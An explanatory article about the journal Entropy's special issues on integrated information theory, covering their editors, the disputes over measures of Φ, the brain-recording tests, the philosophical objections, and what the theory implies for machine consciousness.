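# The journal Entropy's special issues on integrated information theory and consciousness

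## What are these special issues, and who edited them?

Entropy is a monthly open-access journal from MDPI, a publisher in Basel, Switzerland. It began in 1999 and covers entropy and information theory, the mathematics of how far a signal or a measurement reduces uncertainty. Since the late 2010s it has also published several special issues on consciousness, most of them about integrated information theory (IIT). IIT, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness is identical to a physical system's irreducible cause–effect power over itself.

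There are six special issues and one topical collection, MDPI's name for a themed set of papers that stays open longer. Four of the seven are explicitly about IIT. The other three include rival theories or mathematical work on consciousness in general.

IIT falls within *Entropy*'s scope because it defines its central quantity in terms of information. The journal's editor-in-chief, the physicist Kevin Knuth of the University at Albany, explains that scope in a message attached to Ruffini, Kleiner and Kanai's *The Mathematics of Structured Experience*, the newest of the special issues. Knuth writes that entropy was traditionally a quantity related to temperature, but turned out to have deep ties to information theory and inference.

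### How a special issue works at MDPI

Papers in a special issue appear in the journal's ordinary monthly issues as soon as editors accept them, with a label that ties them to the theme. The first paper in Moon's *Integrated Information Theory and Consciousness*, for instance, came out in June 2020 and the last in April 2022, five months after the call closed. According to MDPI's general page on *Special Issues*, a special issue "is not an issue of the journal," so the name is a little misleading.

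An outside researcher with expertise in the topic leads each special issue as guest editor. According to Entropy's *Special Issues*, the editor-in-chief or a designated board member oversees the appointment of guest editors and checks their proposals for relevance. The consciousness issues are a small share of the journal's special issues. A single page of its list showed fifty with deadlines between 15 January and 28 February 2026, on subjects from quantum error correction to the thermodynamics of climate change.

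Anyone can submit a paper in response to a special issue's call. Authors may first send the editorial office a title and short abstract. They then upload the manuscript to MDPI's site, where staff run a pre-check. Manuscripts that pass go to single-blind review, in which referees know who the authors are but remain anonymous themselves. Entropy advertises a time to first decision of 22 days.

If a paper is accepted, its authors or their institutions pay an article processing charge of 2,600 Swiss francs. Busemeyer and Akash, guest editors of an unrelated Entropy issue, gave that figure as current in their call for papers due by June 2026. The charge was 1,600 francs when Kleiner (2019), in *Special Issue at Entropy Journal*, announced "Models of Consciousness" to a mailing list. Kleiner apologised for it, since most journals in the field still charged readers' departments instead, and offered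 to try for a reduction in a few cases of real need. The older issues' web pages now also show 2,600 francs, so they are a poor guide to what their authors paid.

MDPI tells authors in its standard text that articles in special issues are easier to find and "cited more frequently", and that a special issue with more than ten articles can become an e-book.

### Integrated information theory in brief

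IIT starts from experience and reasons from there to physics. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) take it as given that experience exists, then list five properties, called axioms, that they hold to be true of every conceivable experience. An experience exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience (information), a single whole (integration) with definite borders (exclusion) and an inner structure (composition). For example, someone facing a white wall does not see its left half separately from its right half, and the experience leaves out the wall behind their head.

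Each axiom has a physical counterpart, called a postulate. In IIT, to exist physically is to have cause–effect power, the ability to "take and make a difference". A conscious system must have that power over itself in a specific, unified, definite and structured way.

Φ (phi) measures the unity of a set of units in a given state. It is calculated using the probabilities that each possible state of the set leads to each other one. A partition divides the set into parts and cuts the connections between them, which can reduce how much the set's state constrains its own past and future. The set's integrated information is the loss from whichever partition makes the least difference. Two switches that copy each other score above zero, but two that each copy only their own last state score zero, because cutting the wires between them loses nothing. Where candidate sets overlap, only the one with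 the highest score is a complex, and only a complex is conscious.

The issues straddle two versions of the theory. In version 3.0, which was current when the series began, the capital letter Φ stood for the loss that a partition inflicts on the system as a whole. *IIT 4.0*, which came out in October 2023 in a different journal, PLOS Computational Biology, divides the work between two quantities:

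- A small φ, calculated for the system as a whole, picks out the complex.
- A capital Φ then adds up the φ values of all the causal "distinctions" and "relations" inside that complex, and the total is the quantity of consciousness. The pattern they form is supposed to account for what the experience is like.

Version 4.0 also adopted a new measure of information, the Intrinsic Difference, which Albantakis and colleagues present as the only one consistent with the postulates. The IIT Wiki, the theory's own reference site, describes 4.0 as the mature form of a project that began in the early 1990s, but the 4.0 paper describes the theory as still "work in progress".

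### The seven sets and their editors

Fourteen people edited the seven special issues, and three of them edited two each. The first issue, *Integrated Information Theory*, was edited by Larissa Albantakis and Tononi. Both work in the psychiatry department at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Albantakis is first author on the IIT 4.0 paper. The second, *Models of Consciousness*, had five guest editors, mostly from mathematics and physics.

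Kyumin Moon, of the Humanities Research Institutes at Chung-Ang University in Seoul, edited the third issue alone and later its sequel, *Integrated Information Theory and Consciousness II*. Moon's listed interests are largely philosophical and include the mind–body problem, causation, introspection, and the theory of time.

In a paper in Moon's first issue, Georg Northoff and Federico Zilio proposed combining IIT with the temporo-spatial theory of consciousness, which Northoff developed. They then edited an issue on that theory, *Temporo-Spatial Theory of Consciousness (TTC)*, with Andrea Buccellato, a doctoral student at Padua, as assistant editor. Kleiner returned as a guest editor for *The Mathematics of Structured Experience*, alongside Giulio Ruffini of Neuroelectrics, a company in Barcelona, and Ryota Kanai of Araya, a company in Tokyo.

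Albantakis also returned to edit the topical collection *Advances in Integrated Information Theory* with Grasso and Haun. All three co-authored the IIT 4.0 paper.

| Title | Editors | Closing date | Papers and views (date of count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Information Theory | Albantakis and Tononi | 28 February 2019 | 101,697 views (12 July 2024) |
| Models of Consciousness | Durham, Kleiner, Kremnitzer, Mason and Prentner | 28 February 2020 | 90,588 views (8 February 2026) |
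| Integrated Information Theory and Consciousness | Moon | 15 November 2021 | 14 papers, 76,614 views (28 November 2025) |
| Temporo-Spatial Theory of Consciousness (TTC) | Northoff and Zilio | 30 October 2023 | 11,473 views (25 June 2024) |
| Integrated Information Theory and Consciousness II | Moon | 15 February 2025 | 8 papers, 31,626 views (24 April 2026) |
| The Mathematics of Structured Experience | Ruffini, Kleiner and Kanai | 20 March 2026 | – |
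| Advances in Integrated Information Theory (topical collection) | Albantakis, Grasso and Haun | none | – |

The view counts are running totals that began on different dates, so older issues have had longer to collect views. Most of the views seem to be visits to individual papers. The counters for the fourteen papers in Moon's first issue add up to 71,702 of the issue's 76,614 views, and a single article, Jon Mallatt's comparison of IIT with a more conventional biological theory, accounts for 12,278. The eight papers in the sequel account for 28,522 of its 31,626 views. That is roughly 5,100 views per paper in the first issue and 3,600 in the second, over a shorter period. A view is only a page load, so it doesn't show whether the visitor finished the paper or agreed with it.

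### What the editors asked for

Albantakis and Tononi presented IIT 3.0 as a framework for analysing the causal structure of systems. They invited papers that would "apply, discuss, compare, or extend" it, as well as work on approximations, practical measures and alternative formulations. Their list of keywords does not include "consciousness".

The editors openly acknowledged problems with the formalism. Exact calculation is possible only for small systems because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Three units have seven non-empty subsets, while thirty have more than a billion. The editors also conceded that their mathematics might not be the only way to translate the postulates, and that its relation to other measures of complexity was often vague. These are real weaknesses, and the editors deserve credit for publicizing them, but they are the ones that people already working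 inside the theory would want to fix. The editors' questions did not include whether the axioms are true or whether Φ has anything to do with experience, although the word "discuss" left room for an author to raise these issues.

The topical collection has much the same scope, but Albantakis and colleagues also asked for papers that map the character of an experience onto the causal structure of the system that has it. They described the collection as a "repository" for work that directly addresses IIT, following on from the 2019 issue and Moon's first issue.

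Moon's issue focused on the foundations of IIT. In the call for papers, Moon introduced the theory as one of the most "ambitious and controversial" programmes in the science of consciousness. Moon asked whether it is sound to begin from experience at all, whether Φ is defined well enough to apply to every physical system, and whether it is justifiable to identify a mathematical structure with an experience. If that identification has awkward consequences, Moon also asked how IIT can avoid them. The keywords included animal and artificial consciousness. Both supporters and critics of IIT contributed. Tononi and Albantakis co-wrote two of the fourteen papers, and the rest include sceptical philosophy, brain recordings from flies and a study of schooling fish.

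Moon used the same text for the sequel. It describes 4.0 as the current version of IIT, although the first issue closed almost two years before the 4.0 paper came out. Either someone reworded the older page afterwards or people were already using the label before the paper. The description of the theory also uses the phrase "maximally integrated conceptual structure", which is closer to the vocabulary of version 3.0.

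"Models of Consciousness" came out of a conference of the same name at the University of Oxford's Mathematical Institute in September 2019. The conference booklet from OMCAN (2019), Oxford's network for the mathematics of consciousness, lists all five future guest editors as organisers. Kleiner announced the issue that November with a deadline of 22 December, later extended to the end of February. The call was for formal models of any kind and did not mention IIT. Its aim was to build a community around the mathematical side of the subject.

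It is also the only one of the seven calls with published acceptance criteria. Entropy's *Models of Consciousness* sets these conditions for a paper to reach peer review:

- It has to be new research or a comprehensive review. Comments and lightly reworked versions of old articles are out.
- It has to concern formal models of consciousness, experience or the relation of mind to matter. Pure cognitive neuroscience does not qualify.
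- The authors must specify the sense in which they use words like "consciousness", and the long-term goal of their project.
- A paper that will "merely gesture at some general mathematical structure" is not acceptable, and the editors strongly encourage authors to explain why they chose the structure they did.
- Anyone with a master's degree in mathematics or theoretical physics should be able to follow it, so authors need to introduce any difficult philosophical notions concisely.

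These rules are sensible for a field where equations can easily make a vague idea look precise. Judging how strictly the editors enforced them requires reading the papers.

The remaining two calls promote particular alternatives to IIT. Northoff and colleagues describe a crowded field of competing theories and offer theirs as a possible unifying framework. They propose that consciousness arises from the way the brain constructs its own inner time and space in relation to those of the body and the environment. They asked for comparisons with other theories, but the first item on their list is "empirical evidence supporting" the theory's four proposed brain mechanisms, which suggests that evidence against those mechanisms would be less welcome.

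Ruffini, Kleiner and Kanai based their call on the Kolmogorov theory of consciousness, named after Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce a given set of data. The theory holds that an agent, natural or artificial, builds compressed models of the world to track incoming data and plan its actions, and that the mathematical structure of those models shapes what the agent experiences. Three of the five references in the full text of *The Mathematics of Structured Experience* are to Ruffini's own work. The editors asked for studies of how such models appear in brain dynamics, experiments to validate the link, and design principles that could apply to artificial intelligence.

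## What did the papers find about integrated information, and what did they dispute?

The first special issue invited comparisons between ways of measuring integrated information. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) ran six candidate measures on the same simulated networks of two and eight nodes. No two measures agreed across all the analyses, so the result of testing IIT on a brain may depend on which measure researchers choose.

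### Six measures that disagree

The easiest of the six to follow is whole-minus-sum integrated information. It uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

φ = I(whole's past; whole's present) − Σ I(part's past; part's present)

The first term is the information that the whole system's past carries about its present. The sum adds up the same quantity for each part, taken alone. Two binary units, each on or off, are enough to show how the formula behaves:

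- Each unit copies the other, and they start in random, independent states. The pair's past fixes its present completely, which is worth 2 bits, but neither unit's own past carries anything about its own present. The result is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.
- Each unit copies itself, again from random, independent starts. The whole still carries 2 bits, but so do the parts between them. The result is 2 − 2 = 0.
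- Each unit copies itself, and both start in the same random state. Now the pair has only two possible states, so the whole carries 1 bit, while each part still carries 1 bit of its own. The result is 1 − 2 = −1.

A score of −1 is hard to interpret, because a system can't be less integrated than two units that don't interact. The score is negative because both units hold the same bit, which the formula counts twice in the parts and once in the whole. Mediano and colleagues suggest that the formula is better understood as "net synergy", in which shared information lowers the score. A more recent study, *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, similarly treats the older Φ as a balance between integrated information and redundancy.

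The third case never arises in IIT's own calculation, because that calculation treats all past states as equally likely, whatever the system usually does. This assumption doesn't work for brain recordings, because voltages vary continuously and there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded range. The practical measures therefore rely on the statistics that a system actually produces.

One repair, called integrated stochastic interaction, adds back the information that the parts share in the present. In the third case that is 1 bit, which raises the score to zero. But Mediano and colleagues found that this measure grew without limit when they fed two connected nodes increasingly similar noise. A good measure should have fallen to zero, because the nodes were becoming copies of each other.

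| Measure | What it calculates | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum (Φ) | Information lost after a split | Erratic, and negative when nodes are strongly correlated |
| Stochastic interaction (Φ̃) | Uncertainty gained after a split | Mostly follows correlation in the noise |
| Integrated synergy (ψ) | Predictive information that the parts provide only in combination | Reflects integration and segregation |
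| Decoder-based (Φ*) | Accuracy lost in decoding the past while ignoring links between parts | Reflects integration and segregation |
| Geometric (Φ_G) | Distance to the nearest model without links between parts | Mostly follows the strength of connections |
| Causal density | Average flow of information from one part to another | Reflects integration and segregation |

Segregation here means that the parts keep some independence while the system still behaves as one. The paper recommends further work on the three measures that reflect both integration and segregation.

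Each node's next value in these simulations was a weighted sum of the current values of the nodes feeding into it, plus noise. The researchers only considered splits into equal halves, so that differences in how the measures choose a partition would not affect the comparison. Eight nodes can be split this way in 35 ways.

The paper also ranks six eight-node networks with different layouts. A fully connected network came last on all six measures. A ring in which influence travels one way came first on four and second on the other two. The measures therefore agree to some extent, but this isn't very reassuring, because a one-way ring is about as simple as a looped circuit can be. A "small-world" network, which adds two long-range shortcuts to a two-way ring, never placed above fourth. The paper reports a correlation of about −0.4 between several of these rankings and a standard small-world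 index. The printed rankings give a weaker correlation, between about −0.2 and zero, and six networks are too few for either figure to be strong evidence.

None of this refutes IIT, because the six measures are stand-ins for the theory's own Φ. All three researchers discussed this difference again in Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*. They argue that such measures are wrongly called approximations and are in fact proxies. Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path because physicists can calculate its error, whereas gross domestic product is only a proxy for living standards because no formula connects the two.

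Barrett and colleagues argue that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The formula requires the probability of the next state given only the present one, but brain activity also depends on earlier states. It also requires finding the maximum over every way of dividing the system into units, time steps and states, and they say nobody has investigated how to do this.

### A unique measure and new software

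IIT's developers argue that only one of the many proposed formulas can be right. In *Mechanism Integrated Information*, Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) reason that an experience has a definite quantity and quality, so the result can't depend on which measure a researcher chooses. Earlier versions of the theory had borrowed standard tools for comparing probability distributions, and Barbosa and colleagues admit that there was no principled reason for using the first of them.

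The paper is about mechanisms, meaning subsets of units within a system, and how strongly each one constrains the past or future states of other units. A suitable measure must be zero only when a partition changes nothing. It must grow when a mechanism fully controls an extra unit and shrink when the extra unit is pure noise. It must also refer to one specific state. The researchers prove that only one formula, apart from a scaling constant, has all these properties:

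intrinsic difference = the largest value, over all states, of p × |log(p/q)|

Here p is the probability of a state with the mechanism intact, and q is its probability after the partition.

Suppose unit A is on and fully determines unit B. "B on" has a probability of 1 with the connection and 0.5 without it, so B's score is 1 × ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding a slightly noisy unit C, which A turns on with a probability of 0.88, raises the score to 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.25), or about 1.11. If a very noisy unit D, at 0.55, replaces C, the score falls to 0.43, less than the score for B alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure in IIT 2.0, would be slightly higher for B and D than for B alone.

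Barbosa and colleagues also changed the rules for partitions. Previously, a partition could leave a mechanism whole and cut away just one of the units it affects, so a single-unit mechanism would be scored on its weakest connection. Under the new rules, a partition must either break up the mechanism or cut it off from everything it affects.

IIT 4.0 adopted most of this, with amendments. In the 2021 paper, a mechanism's effect could be a state that the mechanism makes *less* likely. Albantakis and colleagues explain that 4.0 allows only states whose probability the mechanism raises, and acknowledge that the new formula for causes is not strictly an intrinsic difference between two distributions. The uniqueness proof is an advance on borrowing measures, but it is only as convincing as the list of required properties, which has already changed. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that the rate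 at which noise dilutes information might seem "somewhat arbitrary", but argue that it follows from the other requirements.

PyPhi, the software that Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) introduced in *PyPhi*, carries out these calculations but originally handled only units with two states. This limits its use in biology, where a neuron might be quiet, firing or bursting. Gomez, Mayner and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements*, extended it to units with any finite number of states. The main change was to the software's input table of transition probabilities, which now has to include the number of states each unit has.

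Across ten classes of random networks, with 1,000 networks in each, average Φ rose with the number of states per unit when the number of units was fixed. Two four-state units and four binary units both have 16 possible states and can share the same table of transitions, but they usually differ in Φ. In a small gene-regulation network, the tumour-suppressor protein p53 has three levels. Converting that network to binary units by either of two published methods changed its Φ.

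Adding detail to a model doesn't always raise Φ. In a model of three neurons that sometimes fire twice in quick succession, counting the double spike as a separate state lowered Φ. Results like this show how much Φ can depend on the units and states a researcher chooses.

The extension didn't let PyPhi handle more units, and Gomez and colleagues put the feasible limit at about 10 to 12 units. On a laptop, the new code took about 72 seconds to process a hundred three-unit binary systems, while the original took 32 seconds.

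### Tests on brain recordings

Despite these limits, researchers have calculated versions of Φ from recordings of brain activity. In *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) looked for the time scale at which Φ is greatest. According to IIT, the correct scale is the one that maximises Φ, and in a conscious system it should be coarser than the finest scale available.

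One paper first used a computational model to confirm that integrated information (Φ) peaks at the time scale of the process generating the activity. It then analysed local field potentials, the pooled electrical signals of nearby neurons, from the brains of flies that were awake and then anaesthetised. The ratio of Φ in wakefulness to Φ under anaesthesia peaked at 5 milliseconds, but raw Φ did not.

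The theory's prediction is about raw Φ, while the ratio shows at what time scale anaesthesia makes the most difference. The ratio could peak at a time scale simply because Φ under anaesthesia is especially low there, so the result doesn't confirm that Φ in the fly brain is greatest at 5 milliseconds. Leung and Tsuchiya extended their model to investigate why the raw values didn't peak.

An earlier fly study gives IIT more support. In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that the pattern of integrated interactions broke down into isolated clusters under anaesthesia. The full pattern also distinguished wakefulness from anaesthesia more accurately than the single number Φ. This fits IIT's claim that the structure of integrated information matters as well as the total amount.

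Darmon and colleagues' test on human EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, was less favorable to the theory. A simpler measure of complexity separated the conditions better than integrated information (Φ) did. If a simpler measure tracks the same changes just as well, a drop in Φ is not much evidence for IIT in particular. This holds even though, as a defender can fairly reply, IIT doesn't predict that Φ will be the best classifier of scalp recordings.

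The same problem affects the best-known experimental work that IIT has inspired. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and use the perturbational complexity index to measure how varied the EEG response is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues call it the most successful proxy for Φ and doubt that anyone would have developed it without some version of IIT. But they say the results are arguably just as compatible with rivals such as global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

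Newer work uses the 4.0 formula directly. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* reports that Φ in local circuits falls during NREM sleep. It calculates Φ with PyPhi for every state of the recorded system, then averages the values, weighted by how often each state occurred. Barrett and colleagues' objection still applies, because the calculation treats a handful of recorded signals as a complete, memoryless system.

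Another line of evidence doesn't require Φ. In a 2019 *Entropy* paper, Andrew Haun and Tononi linked the feeling of visual space to networks of neurons wired as a grid. Unlike a scattered set of units, a patch of neighbouring units in a grid can't be divided without cutting a connection. The overlaps between these patches have the same structure as those between spots in the visual field. Barrett and colleagues regard this as a notable achievement that no other major theory has matched. However, the match is between an experience and a toy network, so it shows that IIT could explain spatial experience, not that brains work that way.

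### Two philosophical objections

The issues also printed papers that questioned the theory's foundations. In *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, Moon (2019), who later edited two of the issues, challenged the exclusion postulate. In IIT 3.0, this postulate allows each mechanism only one cause and one effect, whichever is most irreducible. IIT's developers justified the rule with a version of Occam's razor, which says that causes should not be multiplied unnecessarily. Moon points out that keeping causes few does not require limiting them to exactly one.

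Moon offers a better argument for the postulate. If a mechanism contributed two causes to one experience, say one that produces red and another that produces blue, the same part of the visual field would be red and blue at once. We don't experience colors that way, so the cause must be unique.

But two or more candidates can tie for the maximum. Each would give the experience a different character, so the theory then doesn't determine what the experience is like. Moon credits the neuroscientists Stephan Krohn and Dirk Ostwald with raising this problem systematically, using a case where three candidate causes tied. IIT's developers had proposed picking the candidate that involves the most units. Krohn and Ostwald preferred the one with the fewest, but in their own example that rule still left two candidates.

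Moon proposes discarding all the tied candidates. Suppose the present state of units A and B has two equally good candidate causes, the past state of A and B or the past state of C and D. If either is removed, the other still accounts for the present state, so neither makes a difference, and in IIT what makes no difference doesn't exist. Moon's proposal is therefore to use the next-best untied candidate.

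This is ingenious, but the runner-up seems to fail the same test, because the two stronger causes still account for everything without it. Moon has to disqualify the tied candidates before examining the runner-up, and it's not obvious why the order should matter.

IIT 4.0 answers most of Moon's problem. Barbosa and colleagues, whose references include Moon's paper, had suggested leaving tied causes and effects out of the structure until the tie is resolved. They expected ties to be rare and brief in real, noisy systems. Albantakis and colleagues instead choose whichever tied option gives the system the highest Φ. They say that if options are still tied, the resulting structures will generally be identical from the system's own perspective, so the experience is the same either way. That would answer the objection, but they don't prove it.

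When overlapping systems tie for the most integrated information, IIT 4.0 selects the next-best system that is unique, as Moon recommended for mechanisms. This seems to conflict with the theory's principle that "what exists is what exists the most", because it rules out the systems with the most integrated information.

The other objection concerns what IIT says is real. In *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* (2023), Cea, Negro and Signorelli point out that IIT 4.0 treats consciousness as fundamental and physical things as an "operational" description of what an observer can manipulate and measure. This is a form of idealism, but IIT also endorses realism, the view that a world exists independently of our minds. If only experiences truly exist, it is unclear what that world is made of.

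Cea and colleagues reject three possible solutions and adopt a fourth, that IIT's realism should mean only that experiences other than one's own exist. This is consistent, but those experiences would then have to make up the external world. Barrett and colleagues argue that IIT fills all of space with complexes, nearly all of which have minimal experiences. That would provide enough experiences to make up an external world, but one would have to accept that a rock is made of them. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics of Φ, but it does mean that IIT's defenders can't present the theory as neutral about metaphysics.

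### Is the theory unscientific?

The dispute became much more heated in September 2023, when more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Klincewicz and colleagues made the case at greater length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), arguing that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Critics in this group also object to IIT's implication that consciousness is nearly everywhere (panpsychism) and worry that it will lead people to attribute moral status too widely.

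Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025). They see the dispute as a clash between two paradigms. Most of the field assumes that consciousness is a kind of computation and looks for the function it performs, whereas IIT begins with experience. They think the attack reflects a crisis in the computational approach.

That reply explains why the two sides misunderstand each other, but an unusual starting point doesn't make a theory testable. Barrett and colleagues more helpfully distinguish between "weak" and "strong" IIT. Researchers using the weak version look for measurable features of brain activity that go along with consciousness, and the magnetic-pulse experiments show that this approach can produce good science. The strong version identifies every experience with the quantities in IIT's formulas. The critics are right that the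 existing evidence doesn't test this core claim, and right to object when people present proxy results as tests of it.

The stronger charge that IIT is untestable even in principle goes too far. IIT implies, for example, that neurons contribute to an experience even while they are silent. Disabling silent neurons should therefore change what someone experiences, even though the firing in their brain stays the same. Testing this prediction would be extremely difficult, but it could turn out to be false.

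Moon's second issue had already carried a defence of IIT against the pseudoscience label. In *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* (2024), Ruan and Li divide the theory into an account of autonomous or highly complex systems and a further claim that such systems are conscious. They blame much of the criticism on the gap between these levels and think IIT needs additional elements to close it. On this view, the existing theory explains what makes a system autonomous better than what makes one conscious, which is a large concession for a defence of IIT.

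## What do the issues imply about conscious machines?

Only the strong version of IIT implies an answer to whether machines are conscious. If an experience is identical to a system's causal structure, then the answer for a computer depends on how its physical parts affect one another. Albantakis and colleagues write that consciousness is "about being, not doing", and a computer's behaviour and software don't settle whether it is conscious.

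A feed-forward system has zero integrated information, however capable it is, because some part of it influences the rest and gets nothing back. Albantakis and colleagues accept that an unconscious machine could in principle do everything a conscious being does, since a feed-forward system can reproduce the input–output behaviour of any looped system with discrete states.

This rule applies to hardware, so one has to analyse the chip to get IIT's answer. Engineers call some neural networks feed-forward because of the order of their calculations, but the chips that perform those calculations have loops in their memory and clocks.

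IIT allows for conscious machines. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are, but a simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would not. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, compare such a simulation to one of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, that consciousness isn't a kind of computation. A simulated star lacks gravity because gravity depends on mass. A simulated calculation is still a calculation, so a simulated brain could be conscious if consciousness is a kind of computation.

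### A computer that imitates four logic gates

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) supports the verdict with a worked example, in which a simple stored-program computer exactly simulates a small target system. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a research proposal that Marshall, Findlay and colleagues wrote for a prize, summarises the numbers.

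The target has four units and the computer has 117. Some of the computer's units hold the current state of the simulation, others store the target's transition rules, and a selector circuit combines the two to find the next state. A clock then lets the computer move on to the next step. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the target indefinitely.

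The four target units form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a system φ of zero and breaks into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) reports that small complexes form in the memory registers and the clock.

The researchers then changed the target to one that follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The new target had a very different causal structure, but the computer's stayed much the same. According to IIT, then, whatever tiny experiences the computer has are unrelated to what it is simulating.

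The researchers could analyse as many as 117 units because this design funnels its activity through a few bottlenecks, which allow shortcuts in the calculation. The bottlenecks also keep the computer from forming one large complex. Marshall and colleagues argue that a bigger computer of the same type could simulate any system and would still be fragmented. This extrapolation is plausible for this design, but nobody has done the calculation for a processor that runs modern AI.

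*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects to starting the analysis from hardware elements. IIT is supposed to consider a system from its own perspective, but "logic gate" and "register" are an engineer's categories. An analysis from the system's perspective would begin with its own states and transitions.

IIT has a partial answer, because its search for the scale with the highest φ also covers larger units made of several small ones. Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the computer's gates this way still doesn't recover the target's causal structure. They also require any larger unit to have integrated causal power of its own, which rules out many groupings a programmer would find natural. A functionalist, who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness, has no reason to accept that requirement.

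This conclusion applies only to conventional computers, which store programs and data in memory and execute instructions step by step. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether quantum computers or neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, could have a high Φ. They propose to build a model of a neuromorphic computer and analyse it while it simulates another system. IIT therefore doesn't rule out conscious AI, and it implies that moving a program to a different kind of chip could create a conscious system without changing what the program does.

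### Removing the feedback

In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, published in Entropy in November 2019, Hanson and Walker turn this oddity into an objection to IIT. A philosophical zombie is a system that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experience. Earlier feed-forward imitations of looped systems needed far more resources, so a defender of IIT could say that Φ tracks efficiency. Hanson and Walker built zombies with the same number of units and states as the looped systems they imitate.

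Their method has four steps:

1. List the system's overall states and the transitions between them, ignoring which units are on or off in each state.
2. Divide the states into two equal blocks so that all the states in a block move to the same block next. A new first unit records which block the system is in. Its next value depends only on its present one, so it needs no input from any other unit.
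3. Halve each block by the same rule. A second unit records the half, and needs input only from itself and the first unit.
4. Continue until every state has its own code.

The smallest useful case is the pair of units from the previous section, A and B, which copy each other. If they have the same value, they keep it, and if they differ, they swap values and still differ. The first new unit, P, can therefore record whether they differ (P = A xor B, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on), and the second, Q, can record the value of A.

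| A, B now | A, B next | P, Q now | P, Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

P never changes. At each step, Q becomes Q xor P, so it flips if P is 1 and stays the same if P is 0. Both versions have four states with matching transitions, but in the new units, P influences Q and Q does not influence P.

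To calculate Φ, IIT 3.0 cuts the connections between two parts in one direction only. Q does not influence P, so cutting from Q to P removes nothing and Φ is zero. The whole-minus-sum formula still gives 1 bit, because the pair's past carries 2 bits about the pair's present, while P's past carries 1 bit about P's present and Q's past carries none about Q's. The zero comes from the one-way cut, which Hanson and Walker say builds in the assumption that consciousness requires feedback. The justification in IIT is that every part of a unified whole must both affect the rest and respond to it.

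Hanson and Walker's main example has three units and eight states. The original version consists of two XNOR gates and one XOR gate connected in loops, and its Φ is above zero in every state for which Φ is defined. In the recoded version, the first unit flips at every step, the second keeps its value and the third copies the second. Its Φ is zero because the first unit isn't connected to the other two.

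The trick works only if the transitions have enough symmetry to halve the blocks evenly each time, and Hanson and Walker acknowledge that some eight-state computations can't run on three units without feedback. For those, they use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem from the 1960s, which they take to guarantee a feed-forward version of any such system, though possibly a larger one.

"Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies" concludes that Φ depends on an arbitrary choice of labels for a system's states. It argues that a measure of consciousness should give the same result for any two systems whose state transitions match.

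### Does the wiring matter?

Three weeks earlier, in *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same mathematics. MDPI lists the paper under the first special issue on IIT.

Albantakis and Tononi examined all 40,320 three-unit systems in which every state has exactly one predecessor. Of these, 5,040 cycle through all eight states before repeating. If the labels on the states are ignored, these 5,040 systems are indistinguishable, since each is a ring of eight states in which each state fully determines the next. Yet a simplified version of Φ differed among them and was zero for some.

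Albantakis and Tononi conclude from this that a diagram of overall states leaves out how the parts of a system constrain each other. They add that replacing one part of a larger system with another that has matching transitions usually changes what the larger system does, unless someone also alters the part's surroundings. In the two-unit case, suppose a lamp is connected to B. The recoded device has no unit that carries B's value, so the lamp needs an extra gate to compute P xor Q.

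That is a fair point against treating the labels as arbitrary. The two devices are physically different, and an engineer could tell them apart by flipping one unit at a time. In the original, flipping either unit affects the other, whereas in the recoded device flipping Q never affects P. But the extra gate is also feed-forward, so adding it restores the lamp's behaviour while leaving Φ at zero, and the recoded device is still a zombie.

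Under IIT, machines that do the same thing can differ in consciousness, and the theory's developers accept this. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) uses circuits for an electronic toll booth, with and without feedback, to argue against IIT. Albantakis and colleagues use a toll booth to illustrate the theory, describing three circuits of three units each that open a gate after eight coins and go through matching internal states. One has a Φ of 21.01, another has a Φ of 3.64, and the third is feed-forward and splits into three tiny complexes.

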